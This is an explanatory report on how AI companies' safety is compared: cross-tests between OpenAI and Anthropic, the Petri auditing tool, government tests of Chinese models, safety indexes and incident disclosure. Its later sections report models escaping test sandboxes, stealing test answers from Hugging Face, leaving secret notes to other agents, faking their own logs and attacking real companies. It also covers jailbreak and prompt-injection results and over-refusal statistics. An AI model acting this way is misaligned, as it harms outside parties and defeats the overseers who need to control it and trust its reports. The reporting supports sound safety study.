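| Avoiding deceptive or forbidden actions in staged dilemmas | OpenAI | o3, Sonnet 4 | o4-mini, Opus 4 with reasoning on |
| Refusing to help with simulated drug-making, weapons and terrorism | Anthropic | o3, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini |
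| Not refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | o3 |

Neither company did better overall that summer. The results depended on which models were compared, and some of the widest gaps were between models from the same company. OpenAI ran 13 staged dilemmas 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two developers, although each had one reasoning model near the top and another near the bottom. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, but was more worried by OpenAI's other three models.

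o4-mini's ranking changed with the tester. OpenAI found it strongly resistant to jailbreaks, but Anthropic found it willing to give detailed help with simulated misuse, often after little more than a direct request. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, while Anthropic's automated testers held long conversations and could give the model permissive instructions at the start. A model that recognises well-known jailbreaks can still comply with harmful requests that seem to come from a plausible employer.

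Each company's tests could favour either side. OpenAI's testers found many of their prompts by probing OpenAI's models for weaknesses, then ran them on Claude. Such prompts are likely to work less well on a model they weren't designed for, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well. But OpenAI already used these tests in its own releases and had had time to improve its models' scores. Anthropic relied on Claude to conduct and score much of its testing. It also used a text format that went against OpenAI's advice for its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

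OpenAI's automated judge made more errors on Claude's answers than on those of OpenAI's own models. In one prompt, a landlord wanted a respectable-sounding way to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities. Opus 4 suggested lawful criteria such as credit checks and references and said they must apply equally to everyone, but the judge marked the answer as a failure. After reading many such answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the judge's errors caused most of Claude's small deficit against o3 on this test, a conclusion that is credible partly because it helped a competitor.

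Small changes to the set-up also affected the scores. In another test, a model acting as a maths tutor had to avoid giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. OpenAI's models did better when given instructions in a "developer message", a channel that Claude lacks. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left those scores out of the main comparison to keep it fair. But a business building a tutor on GPT-4.1 would presumably use the developer message, so testing models under equal conditions can make the test less like how the product is used.

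### Refusing or guessing

The two Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy. The OpenAI models nearly always attempted an answer, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On a set of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

Running the same tests on rival models produces no clear winner. Suppose, for example, that two models each face 100 questions and are right on 40% of those they answer.

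| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 70 | 5 |
| Right answers | 12 | 38 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 57 |
| Share of given answers that are right | 40% | 40% |

The cautious model gives fewer wrong answers, the bold one gives more right answers, and they are equally accurate when they answer. To choose between them, a user has to decide how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a right one. If that ratio is w, the cautious model's net value is 12 − 18w and the bold one's is 38 − 57w, which are equal when w is 2/3. Someone playing a pub quiz would set w near zero and prefer the bold model. For someone checking a drug dose, w might be 10. Both values are then negative, and the cautious model wins only because it answers less often.

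OpenAI interpreted the refusals as a sign that Claude knew when it was uncertain. The results by topic only partly support this. On music questions, Sonnet 4 refused more often than Opus 4 (81% of the time versus 62%), but it was right on only a quarter of the questions it answered, while Opus was right on half.

OpenAI had also turned off web browsing, because these questions were almost trivial for current models with browsing on. The test therefore measured the gap in refusals under conditions that many users of the finished products would rarely encounter.

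In Anthropic's tests, o3 refused too much. It wrongly refused in about 4% of extreme cases, against less than 1% for Sonnet 4, and eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that o3 often refused even fairly harmless prompts. Each company found its competitor's model overcautious, OpenAI on trivia and Anthropic on sensitive requests. Either company could have cited a real test to advertise that its own model, Claude or ChatGPT, "refuses less."

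OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions and said it was not attempting an exact comparison. But it also said several times in the same post that GPT-5, released after the tests, had improved on the weaknesses. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5, so that claim rested on OpenAI's comparison of its new model with its old ones.

### The second round

The companies that took part in the exercise were also in dispute. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month over an alleged breach of its terms of service. According to TechBriefly (2025), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called the two events unrelated, and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

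OpenAI and Anthropic nearly held a second round of tests on each other's models in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks in September. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* relayed the proposed terms. A legally binding agreement would have given each company API access to the other's released models, but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the plan for unknown reasons.

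Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A tester could use a competitor's answers to train a cheaper imitation, and a written warning from a competitor could become evidence in court if the developer ignored it and someone was hurt. Musk, who had proposed something similar, said "the liability in that case would be enormous". That liability gives company lawyers a reason to avoid such tests, but it would also make the warnings harder to ignore. The proposed deal was weaker than Musk's version because it would test models only after their release, too late to stop it.

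### Petri

Anthropic has since turned part of its method into a public tool called Petri, released in October 2025. Petri uses one AI model, the auditor, to test another. A researcher briefly describes a situation, such as an office assistant that discovers fraud. The auditor then simulates the users, documents and tools, and adapts to what the tested model does. A third model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for deception, flattery and other faults.

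In the first round, Anthropic ran 111 situations on 14 models. Its charts give these approximate scores, where lower is better.

| Behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Worst scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour overall | 0.15 | 0.42 to 0.44 (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Kimi K2, GPT-4o) |
| Deceiving the user | 0.01 | 0.07 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Flattery | 0.007 | 0.04 (Claude Opus 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
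| Encouraging delusions | 0.002 | 0.02 (Claude Opus 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5 as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but added that the model's frequent speculation about being tested complicated precise comparisons. The order was different for whistleblowing, in which a model reports its employer's wrongdoing without being asked. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 and GPT-5 about 0.25, the lowest of the seven models compared. Anthropic considers such reporting generally inappropriate for today's models, which often misread situations; some tried to report a company for putting sugar in sweets. Someone who wanted an AI system to expose crime might rank the models in the opposite order.

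Anthropic narrowly won the first round, on a test it had written. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) described a larger round in January, with 181 situations, in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were about tied for first. GPT models were the least likely to take drastic action that nobody had requested. Grok 4 deceived users more than other models, typically by doing something unrequested and then misdescribing it when asked.

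These scores are useful for comparing models within a round, but they don't predict how often a customer will encounter a fault. Anthropic calls the absolute values largely arbitrary because they depend on how many of the test situations encourage misbehaviour. The January tests also ran Claude and GPT models with reasoning off by default, to elicit more varied behaviour, but many customers use them with reasoning on.

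### Can Claude judge Claude?

An auditor, like a judge, can be biased, because it may be better at finding weaknesses in either familiar or unfamiliar models. In the January round, Anthropic reduced this risk by using two auditors (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1) and three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1). Each tested model went through every situation once with each auditor, producing 362 conversations. Each judge scored every conversation, producing 1,086 scores.

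Averaging the judges' scores reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. If a judge scored its own company's models 0.06 too low, averaging across a panel of three would cut the error to 0.02. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had one judge on the panel, so equal favouritism wouldn't affect how their models compared with each other. xAI had none, so Grok would look 0.02 worse relative to the other companies' models. The evidence for Grok's deception result goes beyond average scores, though, because Anthropic's researchers also read the conversations and found a recurring pattern. Anyone who doubts their findings can run the free tool with other judges.

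A mixed panel can't correct for the choice of situations. Anthropic's staff wrote or selected them, and the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Claude's developers can therefore find and fix the faults that Petri exposes before a public comparison. OpenAI and Google can do the same, since the situations are public, but Anthropic has had more practice. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would regard its results as neutral. Petri's third version has an optional add-on that runs tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software, which brings the tests much closer to the product.

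Anthropic has also used Petri to compare its models with competitors' in its system cards. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release in April 2026, has a section of these comparisons. An earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview scored at or near the top on most safety measures, in a group that included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Outsiders could repeat the tests on those three rivals, but most had no access to Mythos Preview.

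Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. On Anthropic's own tests of attacks on coding and computer-use agents, however, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier Claude models. Both results measure resistance to malicious attacks on agents, and publishing only the Gray Swan result would have made Mythos 5 look like a clearer advance.

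By the summer of 2026, the comparisons covered six developers. Anthropic (2026) looked for serious misbehaviour by AI agents in simulations with 14 named models, including six Claude models but only one each from xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The researchers set out to find failures, so counting failures by company would penalise the developer whose models they examined most.

### The US government tests Chinese models

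A government may want to promote its country's AI industry even if it doesn't sell a chatbot itself. In autumn 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models, including GPT-5, on 19 benchmarks.

NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Prompt injection was, on average, 12 times as likely to hijack agents built on R1-0528 as those built on the American models. In one such test, R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

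The objection about promoting American industry is serious. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes the work as part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which requires federal agencies to evaluate foreign systems. The evaluation also covered price and whether models repeated Chinese government positions, neither of which has much to do with hijacking or jailbreaks. GovConExec quotes an official's conclusion that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That conclusion is trade policy and goes beyond a finding about three models from one company.

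CAISI also tested copies of DeepSeek's models on its own computers, without any filters DeepSeek adds to its app. GPT-5 can't be downloaded, so CAISI could test it only through OpenAI's service. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to the DeepSeek app, but it is appropriate for a business that plans to run its own copy of a DeepSeek model, and for judging misuse, because a criminal can download the model and run it without the filters.

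A difference of 94% against 8% is too large to blame on luck, and other researchers can download the same DeepSeek models and check it. CAISI's later reports include some findings favorable to Chinese models, so they don't look like pure promotion either. CAISI called GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably the most capable open-weight (downloadable) model at its release in June 2026. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models and allowed help with developing cyberattacks, but the model seemed more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI also found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. "Chinese models" is too broad a category for a safety ranking, as "OpenAI's models" was in 2025.

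### Britain's tests and the question of access

AISI joined CAISI in evaluating Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI. NIST describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The Decoder reports that on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%.

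A high score here means a model is better at breaking into computers. Kimi K3 is less dangerous than its American competitors by that measure. But its safeguards did not stop it from helping the testers with attacks, so a criminal might still find it more useful than a stronger model that refuses. A tester would have to measure how far an attacker gets with each product while its safeguards are on to compare the risk of misuse.

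AISI has also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but sometimes under conditions far from ordinary use. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models took 19 actions against outside parties during British tests. AISI had given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Readers can't use the total to rank the two companies without the number of attempts for each model.

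A fair ranking of new models also requires their developers' cooperation. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' forthcoming models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month. AISI did test a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Moonshot and Z.ai cannot withhold a model from testing once they publish its weights, because any government can download and test it.

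## What do the independent rankings of AI companies measure?

A business choosing an AI supplier may want to compare not only models' test results but also what the companies have promised, what they publish and how they handle failures. Several outside groups rate AI companies on these things. They usually put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI, and xAI well behind both. They mostly rate documents and procedures rather than outcomes.

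### From 37 indicators to one grade

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its summer edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release.

The institute groups the indicators into six domains. The risk assessment domain covers the testing a company has done, and the safety frameworks domain covers its written policies. The current harms domain combines benchmark scores with privacy, past incidents and military work. The existential safety domain covers plans and research for keeping control of much more capable systems. The governance domain covers company structure and whistleblowing, and the information sharing domain covers disclosure and the company's public positions on risk and regulation.

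The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June, mostly from public documents. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Reviewers had no fixed weights to follow within a domain, so one could base a current-harms grade mainly on benchmark scores and another mainly on lawsuits. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, with 0.3 added for a plus and subtracted for a minus.

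| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F |
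| Governance (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall grade (score)** | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.65) | F (0.47) | F (0.33) |

The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks still rose to B-, from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's winter *AI Safety Index* (2025), although the company had since given up its unilateral pause pledge, the promise that would have been hardest to keep. One reviewer said that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the reviewers also found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine and credited its plans for outside review.

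Small changes in the index mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the boundary. If one of a domain's four reviewers changes a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score moves by about 0.04, more than OpenAI lost. In the winter edition, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is more meaningful, because its score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed.

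The institute admits it can't independently verify what companies tell it or publish, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. The grades don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

### Would other weights change the order?

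The institute averages the six domains equally, which is a choice of weights, just as weighting them by number of indicators would be. Safety frameworks, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten. If the institute had weighted each domain by its number of indicators, information sharing would make up 27% of the overall score instead of 17%.

The choice of weights hardly matters for the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have higher grades than all six other companies in all six domains, so no set of weights could put any of those six ahead. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also fairly secure. OpenAI did better only on risk assessment, where it scored 2.54, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Both companies have a C+ there, so Anthropic can't be more than 0.24 behind. If the other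 five domains shared the remaining weight equally, risk assessment would have to count for at least two-thirds of the total for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic.

Lower in the ranking, the order depends on how much weight the reader gives each domain. xAI did better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment and safety frameworks but much worse on current harms. The institute publishes only letter grades for most domains, and each grade covers a range of scores, so a reader who changes the weights can calculate only a range for each company's overall score.

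| What counts | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six domains equally, as published | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Only current harms | Below 0.7 | 1.7 to 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| Only risk assessment and safety frameworks | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Everything except current harms | 0.64 to 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.70 |

Readers who disagree about what "safe" means would rank xAI and the two Chinese companies differently, and more evidence wouldn't settle that disagreement. A reader who cares most about harm that has already happened would put xAI last, since the reviewers held the mass production of sexual images with Grok against it. xAI would come first for a reader who wants a supplier that at least tests for dangerous abilities and has a written policy, because neither Chinese company has published a safety framework. If current harms didn't count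 at all, the three would be too close to separate.

An earlier comparison by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies on 42 policies. It handled the problem better in one respect by publishing the spreadsheet, which let readers change the scores and see the effect on the totals.

### Promises

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only what companies have promised in writing. For these ratings, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Wording such as "we will" earned more credit than "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. xAI scored 16%, and Cohere came last with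 8%.

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose an ambitious standard, but a company could score 51% by adopting the best existing provision on every criterion. The highest-scoring companies are well below that, so they could improve by adopting provisions their competitors have already agreed to.

Anthropic's one-point lead in these ratings is much less secure than its lead in the AI Safety Index. SaferAI gives equal weight to four areas. Anthropic did better on governance (49% against 35%) and slightly better on reducing risks, while OpenAI did better on identifying risks and on analysing them. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three areas sharing the rest equally.

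Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score well for a promise it doesn't keep, and give the example of xAI releasing Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also don't measure whether a promised procedure is any good, because a company gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. G42's third place should be read with caution because SaferAI helped the company write its framework. That needn't mean favouritism, since a company that knows what the examiners are looking for will usually do better. The ratings predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy, and SaferAI has since updated them.

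### Disclosure

Disclosure can be scored more objectively than the quality of a policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed each of 100 facts about their main models. Some of these facts concern safety, such as whether outsiders tested a model before release. Others, such as how much water training the model used, have little to do with whether a chatbot is dangerous.

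IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three-year history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did, and more. A company could get a high score by candidly describing poor safeguards, so IBM's score doesn't make it the safest AI company, and Wan and colleagues don't suggest that it does.

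The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the test changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced some indicators and raised the requirements for others. They also added companies they had never scored before. Some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but it no longer did so in 2025.

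### Whether the evidence supports the claim

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, has asked whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, a more useful question for anyone judging a safety claim. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains that a developer can argue either that its model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards make the ability safe. Stein-Perlman had earlier found that, on biological weapons, companies' test reports mostly failed to support the first argument. During the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all switched to the second.

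That argument works only if a company stops users from getting dangerous help and stops criminals from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and running it without filters. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence, though not a complete case, that they prevented dangerous help. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters. xAI hadn't explained what its filters did, and its model answered direct questions about making the nerve gas sarin, although Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the filters might be deliberately narrow.

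The results were different for theft. Anthropic claimed strong protection against criminal groups, but it had added an exception for many insiders just before its standard took effect. OpenAI gave no real detail. xAI said its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief who wasn't working for a government, which Stein-Perlman considered very implausible. Google DeepMind claimed only modest security, and he found the claim entirely credible but the level of security too low. A company can therefore have the best-supported claim without having the best protection, by claiming less.

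Stein-Perlman made these judgements alone and last updated his trackers in September 2025, several generations of models ago. But a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's summer *AI Safety Index* (2025) similarly complained that companies usually don't explain how a given test relates to the danger it is meant to measure.

### Agreement from shared evidence

| Rating | What it mainly scores | Best result | Worst result |
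|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | A mixture of practices, promises, disclosure and some outcomes | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |
| SaferAI's ratings, 2025 | Written promises | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| Stein-Perlman's checks, 2025 | Whether evidence supports safety claims | Anthropic on misuse; Google DeepMind's modest claim on theft | xAI |

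Only the AI Safety Index takes much account of outcomes, and they make up a small part of one domain, current harms. Four of that domain's nine indicators are benchmarks, which have the usual flaws of safety tests. Another covers serious incidents, which the reviewers considered without adjusting for the number of users. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

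All four ratings put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI well behind, but they aren't independent of each other, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The Future of Life Institute took its safety-framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence for that domain. For existential safety, it used AI Lab Watch's list of the companies' published research. All four ratings also rely heavily on what the companies say about themselves. If Anthropic's security were worse than its documents suggest, several of its ratings would probably be too high.

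The raters do at least make their own judgements. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta made firmer commitments, such as monitoring its models after release, while Google DeepMind used phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Different companies also led different categories in Stein-Perlman (2025). Google DeepMind scored highest on planning for dangerous abilities (26%, against 14% for Anthropic and zero for OpenAI), but only 13% on sharing information about risks, where xAI scored 28%.

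### Paperwork and hidden practice

The most common objection to these rankings is that they reward paperwork. A company with careful engineers but few published policies will score lower than a careless one that documents its policies well. The problem is greatest for Chinese companies, which are governed more by regulation than by voluntary pledges. The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, and it accepts that the lack of voluntary commitments may partly reflect a different legal system. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into the assessment.

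Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose criteria companies ought to document in public. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but the researchers consider this part of being accountable. That is a good defence of publishing the ratings, but a buyer still can't use them to learn which company is more careful. The researchers admit that outsiders can't tell without independent audits. The AI Safety Index has the same limitation for safety culture and for practices that companies rarely discuss, such as spending on security. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly recommends using the grades to assess a supplier's governance, not to choose between products.

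Mistral, the French company that came last, complained to Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. The complaint is fair for one indicator, which measures whether a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards. A developer that gives its model away can hardly do that, but its inability to do so is a real disadvantage if the worry is misuse. Openness also doesn't explain Mistral's other low grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud release open models too, and both did much better on current harms. According to Stelling and colleagues, Mistral was also one of six companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework but had not done so.

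### The raters' politics

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), also campaigns on AI safety. Its home page lists the index among its projects beside a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Several of the index's reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the index's web page.

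Alarmed reviewers would probably give every company low marks, which affects the grades more than the order. If existential safety, the domain where such views should matter most, were left out, the order would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might swap places. The same is true if information sharing were left out instead.

The reviewers' views could still favour some companies, because companies get credit for agreeing with them. The index's indicators include whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, whether the company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company that thinks the dangers are exaggerated therefore loses marks for its opinion, whatever it does about safety. But the effect is small. If a reviewer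 weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, going from F to A on one of them would raise the overall score by only about 0.07.

The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also publishes the evidence they saw, so sceptics can grade the companies themselves. This is a better response to sceptics than citing the reviewers' credentials, because people with different views could reach different grades from the same material.

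### Grades as publicity

AI companies don't seem to have used their grades in advertising, perhaps because a C+ is unimpressive. The journalist Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, wrote that independent experts considered Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world", and contrasted this ranking with a reported link between its technology and an attack on a girls' school in Iran. The reviewers had themselves criticised Anthropic over the reported link. They had judged it the best of nine companies on a mixture of practices and policies, but had given it a D+ for existential safety.

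A reviewer of the 2026 index warned about this sort of comparison, saying companies were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. The grades are consistent with that view. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes mostly from governance, current harms and information sharing, and both have a D+ for existential safety.

Companies may still care about their rankings even if they don't advertise them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". The transparency index offers firmer evidence, since in 2024, after a poor first round, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But the pressure seems to have limits. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 index, and Wan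 and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. Six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI, didn't submit a report that year.

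## Who is told when something goes wrong at an AI company?

The independent rankings could reflect only failures that had become public. When an AI model breaks out of a test, outsiders usually find out only if the developer or the victim chooses to tell them. Three US states have passed laws that make developers report certain incidents, but as of December 2026 only California's is in force, and reports made under it are confidential. The European Union has its own reporting rules, but they don't produce a public list either.

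### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. A day earlier, it had described a separate escape, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

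OpenAI (2026) said the attack happened while GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with their usual refusals reduced. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied their test environment with code packages. They used it to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and stole them from its production database. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' openness.

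METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, gave a fuller account in late August. According to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret notes, and some 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. As a result, the public knows much more about what the models did than about what OpenAI knew and when. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

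Fifteen state attorneys general then demanded answers from OpenAI, relying on consumer protection and data privacy laws. According to Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. None of the fifteen comes from California, New York or Illinois, the states with incident-reporting laws, though California's attorney general opened a separate investigation. The Pennsylvania statement describes the model as "released" in July, whereas OpenAI calls the unreleased one an internal prototype that it never meant to sell. The difference matters because a reporting duty that begins when a model goes on sale would not have covered the prototype.

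### Claude on other companies' systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it started on 23 July with 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

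Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It identified the system as real and continued. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

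Anthropic makes its own comparative safety claim in the post, arguing that its incidents differed from OpenAI's because it found them itself, because Claude used an open connection while OpenAI's models exploited a new flaw, and because its newest model stopped. The techniques did differ, which supports Anthropic's view that its failure was more operational than a matter of the models' alignment. Anthropic deserves credit for looking for the incidents, but it looked only after a competitor's disclosure, and Claude's intrusions had gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic itself cautions against reading much into three isolated cases.

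The search also missed a fourth incident from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August among more test runs with internet access, while gathering transcripts for METR to review. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project instead became public through the tester, Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported it on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

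Neither company's July post cites a legal duty to disclose.

### Below California's threshold

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
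- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
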